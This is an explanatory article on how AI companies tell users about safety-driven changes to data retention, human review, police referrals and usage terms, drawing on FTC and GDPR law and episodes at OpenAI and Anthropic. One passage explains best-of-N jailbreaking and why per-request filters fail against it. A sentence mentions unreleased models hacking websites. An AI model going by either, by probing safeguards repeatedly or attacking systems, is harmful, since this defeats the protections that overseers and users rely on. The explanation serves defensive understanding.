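# Telling users honestly about safety-driven changes to monitoring and usage terms

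## What changes, and how users find out

Companies that offer AI models as online services decide what they record, how long they keep it, who may read it and what users may do with the service. They sometimes change these rules, often citing safety. A change counts as safety-driven when the company names preventing harm as a reason for it, even if it also has other reasons. A notice is a message that tells people about a change, though many users find out some other way.

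On 12 February 2026, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, noticed that it had slowed down and felt different. The subscriber had been using GPT-5.3-Codex, a model introduced a week earlier, but the program's logs showed that replies were coming from the older GPT-5.2. The subscriber asked in the forum thread *Ask HN* (2026) whether others had the same problem. A safety rule probably caused the switch. OpenAI had announced that automated monitors would look for suspicious cyber activity and that developers doing security work might be affected. A bug apparently also flagged people who had done nothing suspicious. Despite the announcement, this customer learned of the switch only by checking the logs. By April, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request to the weaker model, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026).

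### The path of a prompt

A hosted service runs the model on the company's machines or a cloud provider's, so each prompt leaves the user's device. Before or while the model answers, the text is usually checked by a classifier, an automated system that labels a prompt or output, for example as possible misuse. If the classifier flags nothing, the user sees only the answer, but a flag may lead the service to refuse the request or pass it to a less capable model, as Codex did.

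The company then stores the prompt and the output for a set time, called the retention period, which is often 30 days. Some business customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, under which the company stores neither after processing the request. For everyone else, storage makes human review possible, in which staff or contractors read a user's content, usually because a classifier has flagged it. A flag can also extend the retention period. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

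Review can lead to action against the account. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may limit API access while it investigates suspicious activity above set thresholds. In Codex, according to Vaughan, repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account. OpenAI may also make a referral, which means choosing to pass a user's content or identity to the police or another outside body, as it does with some threats of violence. US law separately requires the companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even when the customer has ZDR, as it notes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

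A company can change its rules at six points along this path:

- Scope: which models, customers or subjects the classifiers cover. Monitoring a new coding model for signs of hacking is a change of scope.
- Retention: how long the company keeps prompts and outputs, including a move from not keeping them at all to keeping them for some days.
- Access: who inside the company, or among its contractors, may read stored content, and what has to happen before they may.
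- Recipients: which outside bodies may get it.
- Permitted uses: what the company may do with the content, for instance search it for misuse only, or train new models on it as well.
- Conditions of access: what a user must do or accept to get the service. In the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a customer who complained of paying $2,400 a year objected that the new model now required a government ID and a selfie video.

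Retention matters most of the six, because the rules on access, recipients and uses apply only to data the company has stored. The article in The Batch gives the example of a law firm, a hospital or a bank, for which a promise not to train on its data is different from a promise not to keep it. An attacker can steal stored data, and a court can demand it. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, and OpenAI told users that the order covered consumer ChatGPT and API content. The order did not affect ZDR customers, because OpenAI had never stored their data. One ChatGPT user, Aidan Hunt, complained to the court that nobody had warned users. ITC.ua reported that he had learned of the order by accident on an online forum. The change was court-ordered rather than safety-driven, but Hunt found out much as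 the Codex subscriber did.

### Why companies keep data for safety

A classifier that checks one request at a time has no record of earlier requests. OpenAI says it wants to look at activity over a longer period because people probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across several accounts, or disguise a threat as routine research, and each message may look harmless alone. An AI agent working through a long task can also go wrong gradually, for example by carrying on after the user has told it to stop.

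The clearest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic describes in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* (2026). An attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variation independently has a chance *p* of passing, the chance that at least one of *N* passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a hundred and *N* at 300, this is about 95 per cent. A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 will therefore almost certainly fail against a patient attacker, unless some system can detect that the near-identical prompts came from the same source.

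This is a good argument for keeping some record across requests, but it does not settle who should hold the record or whether any person needs to read it, and the companies have differed on that. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI believes it can detect such patterns without retaining business customers' data, whereas Anthropic had required 30 days' retention for its strongest models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic later relaxed this rule after customers objected. Under OpenAI's design, the content stays on systems the customer controls, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with keys the customer controls. Automated software scans it, and OpenAI receives only a signal giving the category and severity of a problem. The Batch objects that software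 the company wrote still has to unlock and read the text, wherever it is stored, so "our employees can't see it" is a weaker assurance than it sounds. Either way, a company that gives safety as its reason for storing data itself also has to explain why a less intrusive design would not do.

### Who is affected

Consumers on free or paid plans accept standard terms they cannot negotiate. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the November 2025 terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat from the position of a consumer in the EU. All six providers could change the terms at any time, giving the consumer 30 days to accept or leave. They could also change the service itself without notice. The Codex episode was a change to the service, because swapping one model for another leaves the terms as they were. A new retention period may mean little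 to a consumer. When Anthropic tightened its retention rule for businesses, subscribers on consumer plans saw no change because Anthropic was already keeping their data, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

Business customers have their own contracts and usually an administrator who receives notices and controls settings. OpenAI lets qualifying organisations choose how long it keeps their data, as it explains in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Some businesses use a model through a cloud platform, which adds a third company with its own settings and documents.

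A change in retention can be serious for ZDR customers, since many have relied on the AI company's promise when making their own. A hospital, for example, may have told its patients that no outside firm keeps their records. OpenAI acknowledges that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or with their commitments to the people they serve. In *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective warns buyers that the term ZDR covers several different promises, each with its own conditions. The exception for flagged images is one such condition.

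The hospital's patients are in the weakest position, along with a law firm's clients and anyone else whose details a customer pastes into a prompt. They have no account with the AI company, so it can't email them or ask them to accept new terms. They will hear of a change only if the customer tells them.

### Where changes appear

A document contractually binds the user and the company only if it is part of their agreement. Pandit and colleagues counted a linked page only where the terms clearly made it part of the contract. They excluded OpenAI's privacy policy because OpenAI states in its terms that the policy is not part of the terms.

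| Document | What a change there usually concerns | Binding as a contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Accounts, liability, how the company may alter the terms | Yes |
| Business agreement or data processing addendum | Retention, confidentiality, security duties | Yes |
| Usage policy | What users may and may not do | Yes, if the terms include it |
| Privacy policy | What the company collects, why, and whom it shares it with | Often not |
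| Help page | Retention periods, settings, exceptions | Only if the agreement refers to it |
| System card (a technical report on a new model) | Safeguards that come with the model | No |
| Blog post | The announcement and the reasons for it | No |
| Pop-up, email or in-product message | News of a change, sometimes with a button to accept it | Not by itself; an acceptance can be |

The details of a change are often in the least binding documents. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of privacy policies from 11 AI providers and 115 supplemental documents, such as help articles and extra terms. Anthropic alone had 24 help articles related to privacy. Someone who checks only the privacy policy can therefore miss a change altogether. A change can also take very little text. Anthropic's help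 article *Covered Models* contains a list of models, and special data rules take effect for a model once Anthropic adds it to the list. Tao and colleagues found that product releases and regulatory action were the main drivers of policy edits, so the launch of a new model is a good time to check. OpenAI published its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) and the model's safeguards a week before the subscriber's puzzled post.

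### Notice and consent

Notifying users of a change does not by itself obtain their consent, which requires that they know what they are agreeing to and can refuse. Consumers get 30 days to accept or leave, which is at best a weak form of consent. They can refuse only by giving up the service, and Pandit and colleagues cite research showing that most people do not read the terms they accept.

By contrast, a ZDR customer who wants to use one of Anthropic's covered models must first have an administrator switch on retention for a workspace, following the steps in Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, unless Anthropic has made an exception. AWS blocks requests to Claude Fable 5 until the customer has explicitly allowed data sharing with the provider. Here the customer acts before the new rule applies, and can refuse by staying with an older model. That is much closer to consent,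 though only the administrator has consented, not the patients whose records pass through the workspace.

### The legal tests

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, has explained how it interprets "unfair" and "deceptive."

The FTC (1983) defines deception as a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, on a material point. A point is material if it is likely to affect what people choose or do about a product. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled. It considers the impression the whole message makes on the people it addresses, so it would judge a notice to corporate security officers by what security officers would understand. Accurate text lower down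 or in fine print may not correct a false headline.

Omissions are harder to judge. The FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even when the missing fact would have been useful. An omission misleads when people needed the fact to avoid drawing a false conclusion from what the company wrote or from what they reasonably expected. For example, if a company truthfully announces "we do not train on your data" but leaves out that its staff may now read it, a reasonable user could still conclude that the data stays private. The stated reason for a change falls under the same test. The FTC presumes that express claims are material and also treats claims that significantly involve safety as material, so a company that writes "we are doing this to keep people safe" must be able to support that claim.

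A practice can be unfair even if it misleads no one. The FTC (1980) requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress later put the same three conditions into the Act as Section 5(n), which *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) quotes. The injury is usually financial. Emotional harm is not ordinarily enough, although a small harm to a large number of people can be. Monitoring itself is therefore difficult to challenge as unfair, because unease about a stranger reading one's chats may not count as an injury, while money lost after a leak would. Whether people could have avoided the injury depends largely on whether they had timely notice and a real chance to refuse.

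The Federal Reserve, which applies the same standards to banks, treats the two tests as independent: a practice may be unfair, deceptive or both. Under the unfairness test, the benefits of preventing harm count in favor of a safety-driven change and may well justify a strict monitoring rule. The deception test involves no such balancing, so a good safety reason cannot excuse a misleading account of the rule.

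The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to handle personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". Articles 12 and 13 require them to tell people in plain language, among other things, why they are collecting the data, who will receive it and how long they will keep it.

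## Deciding when a change needs its own notice

AI companies edit their terms, policies and help pages all the time, and most of the edits do not deserve an email. Users who get a message about every reworded sentence soon stop opening them, including the one that matters. Three questions help a company pick out the changes that call for a notice of their own:

1. Would the change matter to a user's decision to use the service, or to share something with it?
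2. Does it reach data the company has already collected?
3. Does it contradict something the company promised earlier?

If every answer is no, the company can make the edit and log it. If any answer is yes, it should send a separate notice, normally before the change takes effect. If the change applies to old data, a notice is not enough, and the company should either get people's agreement or keep the old data under the old rule. If the change contradicts a promise, the notice should state the promise and the date it ends.

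### What counts as material

The first question restates the FTC's test of materiality. European guidance is more detailed. It comes from WP29, the working party through which the EU's national data protection regulators issued joint advice until 2018. WP260, its guidelines on transparency under the GDPR, tells companies to consider how a change affects people, including their ability to use their legal rights, and how much it would surprise them. Under the guidelines, companies should always tell people about a new purpose for their data, a new company in control of it, or a new way of exercising their rights. They don't need to announce corrections to spelling or style.

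A company can change what it uses data for without changing what it collects or stores, as Twitter did when it used phone numbers that people had given it for account security to target advertising. For changes to monitoring, whether users would be surprised is often a more useful test than whether they would leave. Few people would leave a chatbot because staff may read a tiny share of conversations, but many would be surprised to learn of it from a news story.

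Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, argued in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) that privacy, unlike price, is often a secondary characteristic of a product, so promises about it may be less likely to be material to consumers' decisions. He was giving his own views. On this argument, a company might skip the notice because it expects hardly anyone to cancel over a longer retention period.

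That would be a mistake. Mufarrige himself made an exception for products that companies advertise on privacy, and business customers specifically ask for ZDR. A change can also be material because it affects how people use a product. For example, someone may keep using a chatbot after a change in data retention but stop telling it about their health.

### Rules applied to old data

A retroactive change applies a new rule to data collected under the old one. The leading American case concerns Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Complaint* (2004), the company used its website to collect parents' names, addresses and phone numbers, and their children's ages and gender. It promised in its privacy policy not to sell, rent or loan this information without explicit consent, and never to give out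 information about children under 13. It also promised to notify people of any material change, on the site or by email.

In April 2003 Gateway began renting the information to marketers. On 20 June it rewrote the policy to permit this, did nothing to draw attention to the change, and kept renting data it had gathered under the old promise. It stopped on about 1 July, after earning about $4,608.

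The FTC alleged that Gateway's promises not to share were false and that its failure to announce the change, after promising to do so, was deceptive. It also alleged that Gateway acted unfairly by applying the new policy to details parents had given under the old one. The unfairness charge has the widest reach, because the FTC brought it even though the new policy disclosed the sharing. In the FTC's announcement, its consumer protection director, Howard Beales, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played."

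Gateway settled the case without any admission. The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004) required the company to give up the $4,608 and barred it from sharing data collected before 20 June 2003 unless the people concerned expressly opted in. Gateway also needed that consent before applying any future material change to data it already held. The opt-in rule did not cover information Gateway collected after posting a new policy.

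Visa asked the FTC to clarify that this standard would not apply under financial privacy law, which requires only that customers get a chance to opt out. The FTC (2004) replied that the order did not interpret that law, and called the opt-in remedy "appropriate under these circumstances". The FTC therefore required opt-in consent to remedy one company's conduct and did not make it a rule for every business.

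The FTC made a similar charge nearly twenty years later against 1Health.io, formerly Vitagene, which sold DNA test kits and health reports. The company had told customers that it would share their information only in limited circumstances, such as with their doctor. In 2020 it widened its policy to allow sharing with businesses such as supermarket chains and supplement makers. The FTC alleged in June 2023 that the company had neither notified existing customers nor obtained their consent. The FTC's announcement doesn't mention any data actually reaching a supermarket, so the policy change itself seems to have been enough for the charge. The FTC also accused the company of breaking promises about deletion and of leaving nearly 2,400 health reports in publicly accessible storage.

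1Health agreed to pay $75,000, which the FTC intended to use for refunds, in a settlement the agency later made final. The company had to get express consent before sharing health data with third parties, whether it had collected the data before or after the 2020 change. In that respect the order was stricter than Gateway's. 1Health also had to tell its contract laboratories to destroy DNA samples they had kept for more than 180 days, set up a security programme, and report unauthorised disclosures to the FTC.

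Both companies settled, so neither case produced a court ruling on the charge. Neither change was about preventing harm. A company with a real safety reason would have a stronger defense against an unfairness charge, since the test weighs benefits against injury, but it would still have to explain why it needed the old data as well as the new.

### Earlier promises

A company checking for contradictions should start with the part of its privacy policy that covers changes, because Gateway faced a separate charge over its promise to notify people. It should then look at its contracts, help pages and marketing. A ZDR contract is the clearest example of a promise about retention, but a line on a product page such as "only you can see your chats" counts too.

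Few privacy policies promise to tell users individually about changes. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) used machine learning to label the contents of more than 50,000 English-language privacy policies from 1996 to 2021. In 2021, 73 per cent included a statement about changes. Of these, 34 per cent promised a notice in the policy itself, 37 per cent a notice on the website and 22 per cent a personal notice, so only about 16 per cent of all the policies promised to contact users individually. Among policies that mentioned notifying users, 12 per cent offered a new opt-in. The figures are only a rough guide to AI companies, since they cover websites in general and stop before ChatGPT appeared. The software was also trained on just 115 policies from around 2016.

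In Europe, the GDPR requires a company to tell people about material changes even if it has made them no promises.

### The FTC's position since 2024

In February 2024 the FTC applied its reasoning about old data to AI. Its blog post *AI (and other) Companies* dealt with firms that have promised to protect user data but also want it for their products. The FTC warned that it "may be unfair or deceptive" to adopt looser data practices, such as sharing data with third parties or training AI on it, and to tell people only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms or privacy policy (key passage reproduced in The Trichordist's *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies*, 2025).

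*Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (Crowell & Moring, 2024) advises the law firm's clients that they must tell all customers about any such change and must not apply it retroactively. This advice is prudent but goes further than the FTC, which wrote "may be" and whose orders permit retroactive changes when people opt in.

The FTC's warning about quiet changes was still in its blog archive in May 2026, though the agency had deleted many other posts. In March 2025 it removed more than 300 from its website, most of them from Lina Khan's tenure as chair, Gizmodo reported. It removed others about AI later that year. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* names "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" as one of these.

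An archive listing is weak evidence that the agency still relies on the post. Mufarrige's speech suggests that the agency now wants firmer evidence of harm before it acts on privacy. But he also used the 1983 definition of deception as the governing test, and that definition applies to a misleading policy change regardless of the blog post.

On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that can precede a lawsuit. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and their focus on possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026), citing one unnamed source, reported in *Scoop* that each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC is asking for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguarding practices, and the companies'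 privacy policies.

The inquiry followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites, so it probably doesn't focus on unannounced policy edits. But investigators who have a company's marketing, safeguards and privacy policies can easily compare them and find inconsistencies. The FTC had asked questions more relevant to notices in September 2025, when it ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they inform users about data collection and handling, how they enforce their terms, and how they use or share personal information from conversations.

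### How to tell people, and how early

WP29 observed that most people only glance at messages about policy changes. It therefore wanted companies to send a message devoted to the change, by email, letter or pop-up, and to keep marketing out of it. The message should explain the likely effect on the reader.

WP29 also considered it unfair, not just insufficient, to tell people to check the policy regularly. By Wagner's figures, the average policy in 2021 took 17 minutes to read, so someone who used ten services and checked each one monthly would spend nearly three hours a month reading. They would also have to remember the old wording well enough to spot the difference.

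The Belgian data protection authority applied the same principle in 2025 to an online platform that handled registrations for a conservatory. The platform's policy required users to check it regularly for changes. The authority held that the company must inform users of changes and cannot blame them for failing to check. In *"Check Back Regularly" Clauses* (2025), the law firm WH Partners expected other regulators to follow because such clauses are so common.

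The GDPR sets no general notice period for changes, although a company must tell people about a new purpose before using their data for it. WP29 asked for notice "well in advance" of fundamental changes, such as new categories of recipient or transfers outside the EU, and of smaller changes that still affect people. People need time to consider the change and to object or withdraw their consent, and the company must be able to justify how much notice it gave. WP29 added that even good notice is not enough if the change is so large that the company is now doing something completely different with the data.

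The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), which is still in force, sets a minimum notice period for businesses that reach consumers through online platforms such as marketplaces. Under the text that EU Monitor reproduces, a platform must notify these businesses of proposed changes to its terms in a durable form, then wait at least 15 days, or longer if the scale of the change calls for it.

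The regulation would not normally cover a hospital or law firm that buys access to a model, because the AI company is not bringing customers to the buyer. It might cover a developer who sells a product through an app store inside a chatbot. Fifteen days is still a sensible minimum for customers the regulation doesn't cover. Business customers need longer because they may have to revise promises to their own clients. Thirty days is reasonable for them, since the big chatbot providers already give consumers at least that long.

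### When a company may act first

In an emergency, advance notice can do harm. Suppose a company discovers a jailbreak that gets its model to write working malware, and can block it tonight with a new classifier. Waiting 15 days would leave the jailbreak working, and a notice sent in the meantime would encourage attackers to use it before the block. The EU platform regulation allows for such cases. According to legalblog.ie's *Online Intermediation [EU]*, a platform may skip the 15 days if it is under a specific legal obligation or needs to address an unforeseen and imminent cybersecurity risk. Without such a reason, a change made at shorter notice is void.

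Most safety-driven changes would not meet that standard. A company that has known about a risk for months has foreseen it. If a company introduces a new retention rule with a new model, it chose the launch date and could have told its customers earlier.

An emergency also justifies only the measures needed to respond to it. If an attack is under way and the logs of the accounts involved are due for deletion tomorrow, the company can reasonably keep those logs longer than it promised. Keeping everyone's logs in case they prove useful is an ordinary policy change, which the company can announce before making it.

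Notice after the fact is therefore defensible if the company did not foresee the risk, could not have waited without real harm, and changed no more than it had to. Neither the GDPR nor the FTC Act sets a deadline for such a notice, but related rules allow up to a month. Under the GDPR, a company that gets personal data from someone other than the person it describes must inform that person within a month, or sooner if it passes the data on before then. California gives large AI developers 30 days to publish material changes to their safety frameworks.

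A month is too long to leave an emergency measure unannounced, because once the block is in place, the company only has to write a message, which takes days. Fifteen days is a reasonable outer limit, since a company following the ordinary procedure could have given notice and made the change by then. When the new rule blocks a user's request, the user should be told immediately, without having to search the logs as the Codex subscriber did. If the company decides to make the measure permanent, it should announce that decision in advance like any other.

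### Three changes worked through

Suppose a company adds a classifier that scans prompts to its coding model for signs of hacking. If a flag only stops the answer, most users will never notice, but security researchers will, and for them the change is material. If a flag can also lead to human review or longer retention, the change is material for everyone, since classifiers make mistakes. Running the classifier over stored chats is fine if users already know that the company searches stored content for misuse, but otherwise it is a retroactive change. The company should also check its contracts for any promise that nobody will read a customer's prompts, then notify users before launch, taking particular care to reach the researchers. Later tuning that doesn't change the consequences for users can go in a log.

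Suppose the company extends retention from 30 days to 90 for everyone, to catch attackers who spread their attempts over weeks. Business customers with deletion duties will care, so the company needs to give notice well ahead. It must also decide how long to keep chats written before the change. Keeping them for 90 days would break the rule under which users wrote them, and the Gateway and 1Health orders point towards asking for an opt-in. It is much simpler to apply the new period only to new chats. The old ones will all be deleted within a month anyway, so the company loses very little. If it still wants to keep them longer, it should be able to explain what it expects to find in them.

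Finally, suppose the company starts passing flagged prompts to an outside security firm that tracks hacking groups. WP29 gave a wider range of recipients as an example of a fundamental change, so the company should tell users well in advance. Replacing one cloud host with another would not normally widen that range. 1Health is a close parallel for data already collected, and the safe course is to share only prompts that users send after the new rule takes effect. If a chat suggests that someone is about to be attacked, the company may have to contact the police before it tells the user anything, but it can announce beforehand that it makes such referrals. Business customers also need the notice early enough to pass it on to the people whose details they paste into prompts.

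## Saying what is kept, who can read it and where it can go

A company can send a notice in good time and still tell people very little. Someone deciding whether to describe an illness or a family quarrel to a chatbot needs seven facts. A notice of a safety-driven change should give whichever of them have changed, with the old rule beside the new one:

1. What the company inspects: every prompt and output or only some, one message at a time or a user's whole history, and whether uploaded files count.
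2. How long the company keeps it, in days or months.
3. What triggers human review: a classifier's flag, a complaint, or random sampling to check quality.
4. Who the reviewers are: staff or contractors, and whether they can see whose chat they are reading.
5. Who outside the company may receive it, such as the police, a child-protection body or a parent.
6. What happens to flagged material: whether the company keeps it longer or trains on it, and whether the user hears about the flag and can appeal.
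7. Which exceptions apply, and how often the company uses them.

The retention period should cover records the company makes from a chat as well as the chat itself. OpenAI uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. These summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, a good score that still leaves room for mistakes. A user who deletes a painful conversation would want to know whether the company still has a slightly wrong summary of it.

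Exceptions to a deletion rule need the closest reading, because a company can truthfully promise to delete chats after 30 days "unless we need them for safety or legal reasons" and still keep most of them, since it alone decides what it needs. A notice should therefore say what brings a chat under the exception, how long the company can then keep it, and roughly what share of chats this affects. The notice can put the 30-day rule first if the company keeps one chat in 10,000 for longer, but it should put the longer period first if the company keeps one in five. A company can't predict a court order like the 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT logs, but it can promise to tell users when it receives one, unless the law forbids that.

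### OpenAI's post of August 2025

OpenAI's rules on contacting the police are an example of these facts coming out piecemeal. Many users first learned of the rules from *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a blog post OpenAI published on 26 August about ChatGPT users in mental or emotional distress. Most of the post is about suicide and self-harm, including how ChatGPT responds, which helplines it suggests and where its safeguards had failed.

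The passage on the police is three sentences long and comes about a third of the way down, in a section on what ChatGPT is designed to do, under the sub-heading "Escalate risk of physical harm to others for human review". OpenAI wrote that when it detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". It added that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases", out of respect for users' privacy.

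Al-Sibai reported in the news site Futurism that people were incensed, and described the admission as "buried in the middle of a lengthy blog post". That is a little unfair, since the passage had its own sub-heading in the first main section. But readers had little reason to expect the admission there, because the post's title was about helping people in distress and the sub-heading mentioned human review but not the police.

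OpenAI had published parts of this before. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined its policies from May 2025 and found that they discussed human review of chats for training models. OpenAI's privacy policy also reserved a broad right to share personal data with government authorities, including for the safety of users or the public. Neither statement described a reviewer reading a chat because of a threat and then contacting the police.

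In the post, OpenAI gave a rough trigger for review, named an outside recipient and made clear that it would not itself send the police to suicidal users. The last point was valuable because someone in crisis might otherwise have stopped talking. But OpenAI did not say how long it kept the flagged chats, whether the reviewers were employees or contractors, what the police received, whether the user would be told, or how often any of this happened. The privacy software company Osano asked what criteria OpenAI used to detect a threat, how it trained the reviewers, and what legal basis it had for passing them the data.

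### After Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, before taking her own life, according to the Canadian police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had flagged and banned an account of hers eight months before the attack without telling the police.

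O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to contact the police. They closed the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required at the time. After the police released the suspect's name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account and referred it to them.

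The letter shows that OpenAI already had a threshold for referrals in June 2025, two months before it told the public about referrals in its August post. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, "several months ago", to refine its criteria. It made them more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the banned account.

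The case for a lower threshold is easy to see after eight deaths. But a lower threshold also means that more people who would never have hurt anyone will have their chats read closely and perhaps sent to the police. Reasonable people will weigh these concerns differently, and users can only weigh them if they know the rule has changed.

Users found out slowly. The letter was addressed to a minister, and newspapers reported its contents. At that point OpenAI had not yet announced changes to its rules, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gave the fullest public account two months later, on 28 April. It presented the flexible criteria as OpenAI's current practice, without mentioning that they had once been stricter. The post does not mention Tumbler Ridge, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed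 out, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised to the town days earlier for not alerting the police.

Users could see the change only by comparing the April post with the one from August. In August, OpenAI wrote "we may refer", and the trigger was "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". In April, this became "we notify", and the trigger became "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The April post mentioned contacting the police only over harm to others, but it omitted the August statement that OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases, so readers cannot tell whether that assurance still holds.

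In other respects the April post was an improvement. OpenAI listed the kinds of tool it uses to scan content and explained that reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time. It promised that reviewers' access is limited and confidential, and that users can appeal a ban. It also said it may alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI still did not say how long it keeps flagged chats or what it gives the police. The post ended with an invitation to sign up for policy updates, which helps only people who have already found the post.

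OpenAI could have announced the change in a few sentences: "We have changed when we contact the police. We used to contact them only if our reviewers found credible plans for imminent violence. We now also do so if reviewers see an imminent risk but the user has not described a target, method or time." Publishing this would have told attackers nothing new, since the letter had already revealed the criteria.

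### What OpenAI reports about the police

Users also need to know how often material leaves the company. OpenAI publishes two series of figures on this, but neither includes referrals it makes on its own initiative.

One covers government requests for user data. Non-content requests, usually subpoenas, are for details such as a name, an email address or payment records. Content requests, such as search warrants, are for what the user typed or uploaded and what the model returned. In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, OpenAI may also answer a formal request from a law enforcement agency without a subpoena or warrant. OpenAI published the figures for late 2024 and late 2025, and those for the first half of 2026 come from its *Trust & transparency* page. The table also includes the only published figure for referrals.

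| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests | OpenAI's own referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | Not published |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | Not published |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | Not published |
| July–September 2026 | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published | More than 200 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts, but to only one of ten emergency requests. So the authorities often fail to persuade OpenAI that an emergency justifies disclosure. US law lets the company report national security orders only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for that period.

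The other series covers child sexual abuse material and child endangerment. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. OpenAI explains in an earlier edition that a report may contain the illegal content and information about the user and the victim, and that the centre passes reports on to the police. The number of users reported is smaller, because one user can be the subject of several reports.

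The referral figure comes from a post of 30 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests, how many conversations it had drawn them from, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Still, OpenAI made more referrals in those three months than it received content requests in the previous six. A court has approved the search in most content requests, but nobody outside the company checks a referral before it is made. Reports on government requests therefore leave out what may now be the more common way for a user's words to reach the police.

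The same gap appears in OpenAI's policy on government requests, which took effect on 1 January 2026. In response to a request, OpenAI "will only disclose" user data under valid legal process or in an emergency. The promise is accurate, but it covers only responses to requests. A reader who misses this limit will wrongly conclude that OpenAI never approaches the police first.

Two cases suggest that a referral may contain a user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. According to a report that Rijo cites, OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over his queries without the replies. In Florida, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail that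 he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend. An officer who read the file noted that it held the man's messages but not the replies, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today. The man pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

In the Florida case the messages look damning by themselves, and the officer saw signs of rehearsal and planning in them. But the model's replies can change what a message means, because the user may be answering its question or continuing a story it started. If a company sends the police only one side of a conversation, it should have a reason, and its notice should tell users that it does this. The Brazilian case also shows that "law enforcement" can mean a foreign agency that passes the material to the user's own government,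 which matters more to a user in a country where the police jail dissidents.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo observes that OpenAI has not committed to particular figures. The useful ones would be the number of conversations that reviewers read, the number of referrals by country, and the number of referrals that turned out to be mistaken. Meanwhile, OpenAI is notifying parents in more cases. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that since July parents with linked accounts get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and that OpenAI is working on alerts for paused accounts too.

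### What six companies' policies left out

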